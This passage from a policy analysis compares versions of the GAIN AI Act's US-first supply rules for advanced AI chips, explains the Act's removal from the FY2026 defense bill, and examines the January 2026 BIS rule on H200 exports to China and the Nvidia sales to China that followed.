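The GAIN AI Act would have barred a chipmaker applying to sell to China from giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American customers. If it charged Americans $13,000 for an H20, it could not have sold the same chip to a Chinese company for $12,000 without offering Americans that price too. The wording covered foreign buyers in general, so a discount for a German customer could also have jeopardized the application.

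None of the texts has an exception for bulk discounts. A customer who buys 10,000 chips usually pays less per chip than a university that buys 500. If the larger buyer were foreign, the seller would not know whether the lower price counted as an advantage until BIS issued its guidance.

**No undercutting of US firms abroad.** The Chinese cloud company could use its H20s to serve customers in China, but not to compete with American firms in Brazil. This is the only certification that depends on what the buyer does after delivery, and a chipmaker would probably struggle to make it with confidence. A contract could forbid such use, but if a company trained a model in Shanghai and offered it over the internet to users in Jakarta, the chipmaker could not easily tell which chips it had used.

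This certification appears in the text of the wider defense bill, according to Mondaq's summary of the version that passed and an early Tom's Hardware article on the draft, *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. It is not in H.R. 5885, S. 3150 or the September amendment from Banks and Warren.

### Which chips and which countries

The September amendment covers any chip that meets at least one of several thresholds. Two of them combine TPP with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A chip is covered if it has at least 2,400 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2. It is also covered if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, or if its links to other chips are fast enough.

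The memory limit mattered because the H20 had kept its fast memory. Transformer described the Act as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision to allow H20 exports, and noted that thresholds such as memory bandwidth meant the Act covered the chip.

Neuffer complained that the limits would also cover products unrelated to national security, such as chips for gaming consoles. The two later bills exclude any chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. S. 3150 also exempts from its certification requirement any chip that a company designs and makes only for its own use.

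The SIA also complained that the Act would write outdated technical limits into law. The later bills let BIS add new limits, but only after 24 months under H.R. 5885 and 36 months under S. 3150. In the meantime, each new generation of chips would have been further above the existing limits.

The September amendment's list of countries starts with those under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China and Russia. It adds any country that the Director of National Intelligence believes is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, would presumably have qualified. Chipmakers could not have looked up this second group on an official list, because membership depended on an intelligence assessment.

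H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 replace that test with existing export-control lists, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts the total at about two dozen countries. The bills also consider who owns the buyer. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore ordered chips, the seller would have had to go through the same procedure as for a delivery to Shanghai. The procedure would not have applied to chips that a company with no Chinese parent rents to Chinese customers.

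#### Allies and trusted American companies

The September amendment would have required a license for sales to most of the world, except partner countries on three existing lists. Sellers would have had to give Americans first refusal only when selling to embargoed countries and countries of concern. This was narrower than Tom's Hardware's early headline, which put American buyers ahead of allies as well as rivals. The version the Senate passed also focused on countries of concern, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill*.

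The industry still had good reason to object to the broad license requirement. Neuffer wrote that the Senate draft and Moolenaar's amendment would extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries. A chipmaker selling to one of them might not have had to offer the chips to Americans first, but it would have had to apply for a license and wait for an answer.

The later bills drop this requirement and add something that American cloud companies had reason to want. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centers in any country not of concern without the usual license. To qualify, a company would have to:

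- protect the chips against theft and smuggling
- keep at least half of its computing power, measured in TPP, in the United States
- have no owner from a country of concern with a stake above 10 percent
- undergo a yearly audit or attest each year that it complies.

A trusted company with 600,000 H200s could therefore run up to 300,000 of them abroad. S. 3150 also calls for preferring chips and parts from factories that help revive American chipmaking.

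#### A ban on the most powerful chips?

Tom's Hardware reported that the Senate draft would bar the export of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the destination. Under that rule, Nvidia could not have sold an H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, to a British university.

The report was probably a misreading. The September amendment has the same number, but in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. In it, the senators say US policy should be to deny licenses for the most powerful chips, including those at or above 4,800 TPP. The binding part of the amendment contains no such ban. The SIA's letter, sent three days after the draft appeared, also suggests there was none. Neuffer objected to paperwork, disclosure and controls on gaming chips, and would hardly have left out a worldwide ban on the industry's most valuable products. H.R. 5885 and S. 3150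 contain neither the ban nor the statement of policy.

| | September 2 amendment | Passed by the Senate, October 9 | H.R. 5885, October 31 | S. 3150, November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog test | Same or comparable chip; "backlog" undefined | No present or foreseeable backlog | Same or comparable chip; "backlog" defined | Also defined; "comparable" tied to shared production or supply |
| No better terms for foreigners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
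| No undercutting abroad | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chips covered | Any chip above the limits | Similar limits, according to Tom's Hardware | Data center chips | Data center chips, except those for internal use |
| First refusal applies to sales to | Embargoed countries and hosts of their bases | Countries of concern | About two dozen countries and companies based there | The same |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | No | None reported | Yes | Yes |
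| Ban on the most powerful chips | Statement of policy only | Reported, but doubtful | No | No |

### The case for the Act

Banks and Warren justified the Act by pointing to a shortage of advanced chips. Their September amendment states that demand for these chips far exceeds supply, that Americans have to wait many months for them, and that production for embargoed countries uses capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. It names small businesses, startups and universities as buyers who should benefit. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said that such customers should not be "forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants."

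A startup might have gained less than this suggests. The Act would have put it ahead of Alibaba, but not ahead of Microsoft or Amazon, which order far more chips and can pay for them earlier. No version gave small buyers priority over large ones, and the later bills would have kept officials from adding such a priority.

AI policy advocacy groups supported the Act from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group, published a letter urging Senate leaders to keep it in the defense bill and describing it as a pragmatic measure that favored innovation (ARI, 2025). The group's president, Brad Carson, quoted in MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, compared advanced chips to jet engines and argued that every chip sold abroad is one that Americans cannot use. His argument holds for new chips made from scarce parts, but not for stored H200s that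 no American wants.

Many supporters probably wanted more than shorter waits for Americans. The headline of a 2025 press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, which promotes a National Review article, presents the dispute as one between industry and people who want a harder line on China. When the Senate passed the Act, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* noted that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China more powerful than the H100. Anyone who wanted to keep the B30A out of China had good reason to support a backlog test that Nvidia was likely to fail, even if they didn't care how long American startups had to wait.

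Brian McGrail told Transformer that the Act was "America First, for AI." That approach suited a Republican Congress better than a ban, which would have openly reversed Trump's recent decision to allow H20 sales.

#### Did the AI companies support it?

Large AI companies stood to benefit from the Act, but few of them said so in public. Microsoft was among the supporters, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, a news aggregator's summary from around the start of December. Microsoft had commercial reasons to support the Act, since it buys many Nvidia chips, competes with Chinese cloud companies, and could have used the exemption for trusted US companies to supply its data centers abroad.

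There is less evidence that Amazon and Anthropic supported the bill, though they would also have gained from first claim on scarce chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls, but that is not an endorsement of this bill. In the fall of 2025, Transformer found that none of the major frontier AI companies had published a formal statement on the bill.

Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that companies kept quiet because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line." MacKenzie was campaigning for the Act and offered no example of Nvidia doing this. His explanation is still plausible because Nvidia decides which customers get chips first in a shortage. If he is right, more of Nvidia's customers supported the Act than said so publicly.

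### The case against the Act

Nvidia told National Review that lawmakers were "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", Transformer reported. The company also warned that the Act would restrict competition worldwide in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips.

In the SIA's more detailed letter of September 5, Neuffer wrote that the requirements would be "impossible to comply with as a practical matter" because a company would have to certify that no American had unmet demand. He argued that any American could hold up an export indefinitely by showing interest in the chips, and that sellers would have to publish confidential information about prices and customers, which could raise antitrust problems. He also criticized the senators for adding the measure to the defense bill without a committee review.

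Several of these complaints about the September amendment were fair. An American who asked for chips within the 15 days got priority, but the amendment set no deadline for completing the purchase. Sellers did have to make the price and quantity public. Neuffer's claim that they would also have to publish information about their customers was weaker, since the amendment required only notice of the planned sale and its terms.

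Parts of S. 3150 seem to respond to the letter. The bill sets a deadline for completing purchases, defines a backlog, and says a seller does not have to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. H.R. 5885 has no such protection and lets BIS decide what the public notice contains.

The hardest objection remained that a single documented, overdue American order could stop an export of any size. With thousands of customers, Nvidia would have had to check every order for every comparable chip before signing. A seller could have reduced the risk by keeping some chips in reserve for late American orders, but only if it had chips to spare.

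Neuffer also warned that foreign customers would come to see American suppliers as unreliable and turn to competitors elsewhere. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* makes a similar case and argues that the Act would bring back key features of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia also compared the Act to that rule.

It has some merit for the September amendment, which would have required chipmakers to get licenses to sell to most of the world. It does not fit the later bills, which leave sales to most countries unchanged and remove license requirements for trusted American companies.

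#### The White House

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans in September to take the Act out of the defense bill. The administration worried that the Act would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Transformer reported that Sacks thought it more important to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips than to limit their purchases.

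If chips had been plentiful, Sacks could have had most of what he wanted under the Act, because sellers could have filled American orders and signed the certifications, and BIS could have licensed sales to China. But Blackwells were in short supply in late 2025, so the certifications would probably have stopped the sales that Sacks thought would keep China dependent. Sacks's position also fits poorly with Nvidia's claim that there was no shortage. If Nvidia had no overdue American orders for comparable chips, the backlog test would have inconvenienced it without blocking its sales.

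### How the Act fell out of the defense bill

The Act was in a weak position before the final negotiations, in which the House and Senate had to agree on a single defense bill, because only the Senate's version included it. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's proposal never got a floor vote in the House, according to Mondaq, so the House negotiators had no GAIN AI provision to defend.

By early December, Briefly was reporting that the Act was not expected to be in the final text. The House took up the compromise on December 8 as an amendment to another bill and passed it on December 10 by 312 votes to 112, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The Senate passed it on December 17, again by 77 votes to 20, and the bill became law the next day without the GAIN AI Act.

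No roll call shows who removed the GAIN AI Act, because negotiators settled the defense bill's text before either chamber voted. Members then had to accept or reject the whole bill. Many who voted for the bill may have wanted the Act, as Banks and Warren did, but not enough to hold up the year's defense legislation.

The most likely explanation is White House opposition, helped by industry lobbying and the lack of a House version. December 8 was also the day Trump announced the H200 decision. If the Act had become law that month, Nvidia would have had to certify that it had no American backlog for the H200 or a comparable chip before BIS could license any sale. This would have been a large obstacle to a policy the president had just announced, though the shared date does not prove that the White House had the provision struck.

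The sponsors' separate bills have not restored the dropped provision. PolicySoup's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) still lists S. 3150 in the Senate Banking Committee, where it has been since the day Banks introduced it, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Banks turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require officials, rather than sellers, to vouch for American supply. In July 2026 he got it into the Senate's next defense bill, and Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) promotes it as a way to write Trump's restrictions on the most advanced chips into law.

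## What supply conditions does the January 2026 rule set for sales to China?

Less than four weeks after the defense bill became law without the GAIN AI Act, BIS put several of the Act's ideas into a rule of its own. A chipmaker that wants officials to judge a sale of H200s to China on its merits now has to certify three things about supply:

1. The exports will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips.
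2. They will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise have served American users.
3. China's total will be no more than half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.

The rule does not require the chipmaker to offer the chips to American buyers first, which the Act would have required. Read strictly, the first condition rules out most newly made H200s while memory is scarce, but not the 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in storage. Those alone would nearly fill the estimated cap.

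### Which sales qualify

The BIS rule consists of a preamble, which explains its aims, and a regulation, which is binding. Differences in wording between the two affect how many chips a company can sell.

A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The buyer must be in China or Macau, and the chips must ship from the United States. Exports from other countries still face the presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026), so Nvidia cannot simply ship H200s from Taiwan to Shanghai.

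Exports to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries still face the presumption of denial. A supplier could get case-by-case review for H200s going to an Alibaba data center in Hangzhou, but not to one in Singapore. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that this keeps Chinese companies from using the chips in foreign data centers that compete with American cloud companies, but it also puts all the chips inside China, where they are available for AI training and other sensitive work.

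According to the preamble, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The regulation does not repeat this requirement, but the 50 percent cap has much the same effect. If a company has sold a chip only in China, it has no American shipments to count, so its cap is zero.

BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but a company would need far longer to work out whether an export will delay any of its American orders.

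### No delay to American orders

The rule requires the seller to show that US supply is sufficient and that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would cause "any delay" to an American one. This protects existing and new American orders for any of the seller's "advanced-node integrated circuits". In US export rules, that term includes logic chips made with 16-nanometer or more advanced processes, so it covers Blackwell and Rubin, and probably Nvidia's gaming chips.

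Because new orders count, the seller's duty continues after BIS grants the license. Suppose a chipmaker has a license to send a Chinese cloud company 10,000 H200s a month from June. In August, a university in Texas orders 3,000. If the normal wait for an H200 is three months, the university can expect its chips in November. The chipmaker may still send the full 10,000 to China in August as long as it can deliver to the university on time. If it can meet that date only by using some of the 10,000 chips planned for China in November, it must send 3,000 of them to the university and no more than 7,000 to China.

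BIS does not define a normal lead time. As under the later GAIN AI bills, a long shortage could therefore loosen the test.

The condition covers only delays that the export causes. Nvidia can have a backlog of millions of Blackwells and still truthfully certify that exporting an H200 from its warehouse will not delay any of them. But making a new H200 uses memory that could have gone into a B200, and the memory in 10,000 new H200s would supply 7,500 B200s. The regulation sets no minimum length for a delay, so the seller would be in breach if an American cloud company had to wait even a week longer for its B200s because of the export.

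*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that the condition "seems impossible to credibly meet" while suppliers are sold out. McGuire goes further, expecting faithful enforcement to block most or all exports to China. Both judgments fit new chips much better than stored H200s. If few American buyers want the stored chips, Nvidia could export hundreds of thousands of them without delaying an American order.

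The condition also protects only the seller's own customers. If Nvidia buys memory for China-bound H200s and AMD then has to delay a delivery in Ohio, the condition doesn't cover that delay because no Nvidia order is late. Nor does it directly protect a startup that rents chips from a cloud company, although the startup benefits if the cloud company gets its chips on time.

### No diversion of foundry capacity

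The seller must also certify that its exports will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make chips for American users on a "similar node or more advanced" process. This condition is broader than the rule on delays because it covers any company's chips. If TSMC made H200s for China on wafers that would otherwise have become phone processors for American buyers, the seller would be in breach even though the phone company is not its customer.

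The condition may not cover memory, however. "Foundry capacity" most naturally means TSMC's wafer production and perhaps its packaging lines, and SK Hynix and Micron are not foundries because they design the memory they make. Only the ban on delays would then protect the supply of high-bandwidth memory, probably the scarcest input in 2026. That ban covers only the seller's own orders, so Nvidia could take memory from another American chip designer without clearly breaking either condition.

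Representative John Moolenaar, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act in the House, saw memory as the main difficulty. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the House Select Committee on China (2026), he praised the supply certification but doubted that companies could meet it during the shortage. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Moolenaar argued that the rest would need the same HBM3e memory as Blackwells for American customers.

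The letter does not take the 50 percent cap into account. If the cap is about 850,000 H200s, as CNAS estimates, Nvidia could sell its whole stock and then make only 150,000 more:

850,000 − 700,000 = 150,000 new H200s

150,000 × 6 memory stacks ÷ 8 stacks per B200 = 112,500 B200s

That is a serious loss for customers waiting for those B200s, but it is less than an eighth of the loss from making 1.3 million new H200s, the number Moolenaar's figures imply.

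The rule also leaves a gap for chips made before the seller signs. The seller promises that it *will not* divert capacity to make the licensed chips. If it has already made them, it can sign truthfully even if its order with TSMC took wafers from American customers. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Nvidia was going ahead with H200 production for Chinese customers while it waited for BIS to decide on its license applications.

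The Bureau of Industry and Security used looser wording in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which says applicants must show that exports will not reduce the capacity "currently available to U.S. customers". If TSMC opens a new production line and Nvidia uses all of it for China, the export would pass this test because American customers keep the capacity they have now. It would fail the regulation's test if American companies would otherwise have used the line. Only the regulation is binding, but the press release may indicate how generously officials will read it.

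### The 50 percent cap

The third condition limits how many chips of one kind can go to China, however plentiful they are. Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s for use in the United States. At a TPP of about 15,800 each:

800,000 H200s × 15,800 TPP = 12.64 billion TPP

50% of 12.64 billion TPP = 6.32 billion TPP

6.32 billion TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H200 = 400,000 H200s for China

The cap applies to the running total of exports to China, so earlier exports count against each new license. If the cap were 400,000 H200s and Nvidia had already exported 300,000, it could apply for another 100,000. If American customers then bought 20,000 more, the cap would rise to 410,000 and Nvidia could apply for 110,000.

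#### Chips or computing power?

In the preamble, BIS describes the cap as half of the chips shipped, but the regulation counts TPP. For a single chip, both methods give the same limit, as the example shows. The limits differ if a company sells a slower version in China. If American customers have received 800,000 full-speed chips, a cap on units would allow 400,000 half-speed chips, while a cap on TPP would allow 800,000.

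The company might not be able to use this larger allowance. It has to give BIS the chip's specifications and explain any changes since launch. Officials could then decide that the slower version is a different product with no American sales, which would cut its cap to zero.

It is also unclear whether an application that covers two chips can pool their sales under one cap. CNAS, citing Epoch AI, puts total sales of Hopper chips at 4.3 million, about 85 percent of them to American customers. If a company could pool the H100 and H200, which have the same TPP, it could export about 1.8 million chips and make them all H200s. The preamble's references to "the product" suggest a separate cap for each model, and CNAS, IAPS and McGuire all read the rule that way.

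#### How large is the cap?

Nvidia has to give BIS its American shipment figures, but the public has only estimates. CNAS starts from an estimate that Nvidia sold 2 million H200s worldwide. It assumes that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, and halves that to get 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the computing power CNAS expects China's factories to produce in 2026.

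McGuire counts all 2 million as American sales, so the resulting figure of about 1 million H200s is probably too high. The CNAS figure is uncertain too, because nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how many of its Hopper chips were H200s.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* predicts that the combined cap for Nvidia and AMD will at first rise by 150,000 chips a quarter, which would require American customers to take 300,000 more chips every quarter. CNAS more plausibly expects little growth, citing Epoch AI data showing that Hopper sales peaked around the end of 2024 and then dropped sharply as American buyers moved on to newer chips.

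#### Past sales and present demand

The cap is based on all the chips shipped to Americans since launch, regardless of how many they are still waiting for. If Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s at home, it may send China 400,000 whether it has no unfilled American orders or 300,000. In the second case, only the ban on delays could hold back the exports.

The cap can also stop sales that would harm no American customer. Suppose a company launches a chip, ships 10,000 to American customers and has another 50,000 that nobody in the United States wants. It could export only 5,000 of them. The cap allows the most exports for a chip like the H200, which Americans bought in large numbers but have mostly stopped buying.

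This makes more sense if the cap is mainly meant to protect America's lead in computing power. BIS writes in the preamble that the conditions should keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Limiting shipments to China relative to American shipments serves that aim fairly directly, although the rule compares only one kind of chip at a time, but it does little to shorten American customers' wait.

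Officials can still approve an application that exceeds the 50 percent cap, but the presumption of denial applies to it.

### Who counts as domestic?

All three conditions protect users in the United States. The ban on delays and the cap both refer to customers in the United States who will use the chips there, whatever the customer's nationality. Chips that a German carmaker buys for a data center in Texas count as domestic, but chips that Microsoft buys for a data center in Ireland do not, so Microsoft's purchase would not raise the cap for China.

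The rule does not protect American allies' supply of chips. If exports to China delayed a French laboratory's order of Blackwell chips, the seller could still sign every certification the rule requires. CNAS sees a conflict with the administration's program for selling American AI technology to allies, which needs chips from the same production lines.

### When the seller certifies and how BIS checks

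A company can get case-by-case review before certifying anything about supply, as long as it commits in its application to submitting the certification before export. For example, a chipmaker could apply in March with that commitment, receive its license in May and certify in September, just before the first shipment.

Late certification has one advantage: it covers supply in September, which matters more to American customers waiting then than supply in March. But it allows officials to approve a sale before they have seen the evidence, and by September the chipmaker may have finished making the chips. Refusing the shipment then would not free up the wafers or memory already used in them for American customers.

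BIS writes that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it does not list those elements or methods. The cap should be the easiest condition to check, because officials can compare Nvidia's figures with its sales records. IAPS argues that to detect delays, BIS would depend on customers who complain and can link their late chips to an export. Diversion is even harder to detect without the foundries' order books, and foundries have little reason to report it.

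McGuire adds that the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that a company had knowingly made a false certification. Enforcement also depends on officials being willing to investigate. The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals and sometimes overrode other agencies' objections (summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

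### Security conditions and the tariff

The remaining certifications concern security. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe how the buyer screens its customers and guards the chips, and list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment, and the government collects its 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive for testing. Of the chips that qualify under the rule, the tariff covers only the H200 and MI325X, so CNAS expects licenses for those two alone. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion.

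### How the rule compares with the GAIN AI Act

In his letter, Moolenaar likens the supply certification to the GAIN AI Act, and McGuire writes that the rule "borrows heavily" from it. The rule and the Act differ most in what an American buyer can do.

Suppose Nvidia plans to sell 10,000 stored H200s to a Chinese company for $27,000 each, and an American startup would buy 500 at that price. Under the Act, Nvidia would have had to publish the offer, and the startup could have claimed its 500 chips by matching the terms. Under the January 2026 rule, the startup may never hear of the sale. Because it has placed no order that the export could delay, all 10,000 chips can go to China. The rule also lets Nvidia charge American customers more than Chinese ones, which the Act would have forbidden.

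The January 2026 rule's backlog condition is better targeted than the one in the Act's last version, which could have stopped Nvidia from exporting stored H200s because Americans were waiting for Blackwells. The rule would stop those exports only if they made an American customer wait longer.

For new chips, the rule is in some ways stricter than the Act. It covers every advanced chip the seller makes, while the Act covered only the same chip and comparable ones. Under the later GAIN AI bills, sellers also had to state only what they could reasonably foresee over the next 12 months, whereas BIS requires them to certify outright that they will not divert capacity.

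| | GAIN AI Act | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to American buyers | Public notice and at least 15 days to respond | None |
| American orders | No backlog for the same or a comparable chip | No delay caused by the export to any of the seller's advanced chips |
| Production capacity | No foreseeable loss to American customers | No diversion of foundry capacity from American users |
| Limit on quantity | None | 50 percent of US shipments since launch |
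| Prices and terms | No better for foreign buyers | No condition |
| Who counts as domestic | US persons | Customers in the United States, for use there |
| Destinations | About two dozen countries in the later bills | China and Macau |
| When the seller certifies | With the application | With the application or before export |
| If the certification is missing | BIS must deny the license, in the September text | Presumption of denial |

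The Act would also have been harder to undo, because only Congress could have repealed it. BIS issued the January 2026 rule without asking for public comment and can revise it the same way, so CNAS treats the rule as a statement of current policy more than a firm limit. The large revision of November 2026 appears to have left the supply conditions unchanged, since none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects them.

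## What has happened to chip sales to China under the January 2026 rule?

Nvidia sold at most about $3.3 billion of licensed chips, or roughly 120,000 H200s, to China in the rule's first nine months. By November 17, 2026, it had stopped shipping them. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million, and the Chinese government's limits on purchases probably explain most of the gap between orders and sales. There is no public record of BIS refusing, delaying or reducing a license because American buyers were waiting for chips.

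### Licenses but no deliveries

When BIS issued the rule in January, BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reported that it would probably start H200 shipments. On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold an H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia said the same week that it had US licenses for "small amounts", Reuters reported.

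Besides a US license, Chinese buyers needed the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, to approve each purchase. The commission held orders back for months. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) attributes these restrictions to a push to support Chinese chipmakers.

### Production stops and restarts in March

On March 5, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and switched the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin. According to Asia Times, Nvidia had decided that it could not stay in limbo between US and Chinese regulators. On March 17, Jensen Huang told reporters that Nvidia now had licenses for "many customers in China" and was restarting production. He said the outlook had been different a couple of weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*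 (2026).

The switch suggests that the two chips compete for capacity, but it is weaker evidence of how easily one can replace the other. The chips' processors need different manufacturing processes, so Nvidia may have moved packaging capacity, traded older wafer orders for newer ones, or counted on TSMC to convert equipment. Neither company responded to questions about the report at the time, so it is unclear which of these happened or how many chips were involved.

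A chip also takes months to make, from blank wafer to finished package, so the factories' output could not have changed much in 12 days. The two reports are mostly evidence about Nvidia's plans, which the company can evidently change within weeks when its prospects in China change. American customers may have received some extra Vera Rubin chips as a result, but there is no public figure for how many.

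### The first deliveries

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that, as far as he understood, China had still not been able to get H200s, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*. In May, Reuters reported that US officials had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other companies had also received approvals covering Nvidia and AMD chips by July 14.

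Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that day that there had been "very few shipments" under these licenses. Legis1, which covers Congress, reports that BIS had by then approved licenses for about $10 billion of H200 chips. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per chip, that would be about 370,000.

The Chinese government began to relax its restrictions at about the same time. According to The Information, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. That division makes sense for a government trying to build its own chip industry, because Chinese chips cannot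 yet match the H200 in training, while inference gives Chinese chipmakers a large market.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of these kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, writes that the delivered chips also could not leave Hong Kong. That is probably a mistake, since the Financial Times reported that they entered the mainland and Reuters later reported that China had let some chips in.

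Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of the total. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that licensed H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the Chinese sales were below $0.89 billion. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25:

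$0.89 billion + $2.4 billion ≈ $3.3 billion

$3.3 billion ÷ $27,000 per H200 ≈ 122,000 H200s

The number of chips would be smaller if customers paid more for each one, or if the sales included other hardware, such as complete boards.

Some of those 122,000 chips may not have reached the mainland. Reuters reported in early November that "several" large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, which could easily total less than half of them. Some of the rest may have been among the 600,000 H200s then in Hong Kong. Reuters does not say who owned the chips in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly five times what Nvidia had recorded in sales, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

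Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China.

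The important news was that shipments had stopped. The forecast alone would have meant little, because in August NVIDIA had also assumed no revenue from data center processors in China for the coming quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

Chinese policy is a more plausible explanation for the halt than a shortage of H200s, since hundreds of thousands were waiting in Hong Kong. If the July report was right, the roughly 120,000 chips sold by October were more than half of what Chinese officials were prepared to approve, and there may have been few approved orders left to fill. But the halt came after sales had risen to at least 2.7 times their level in the previous quarter.

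As far as is publicly known, US officials had not withdrawn any licenses. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) describes the halt as coming despite US permission. The rule BIS filed the day before dealt mainly with data centers outside China. But political pressure on Nvidia had grown. Huang had resigned the previous week amid a scandal linked to the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. On the day of the earnings call, the company announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, Technopolis News reported. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle.

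Nvidia also had commercial reasons to give up the sales. Kress had said in August that H200 shipments to China lowered the company's overall profit margin. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double the next year, but Kress expected it to grow only about 70 percent because supply was limited. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of data center revenue and caused political trouble. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia chose to stop the sales, and that it lost little by doing so because of the Chinese limits.

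Huang, back as chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America should always have the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. This is close to the principle behind supply-priority rules, although Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. With both parties this hostile, Nvidia seems unlikely to resume shipments soon, even though the January rule still allows them.

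### Did the supply conditions ever decide an outcome?

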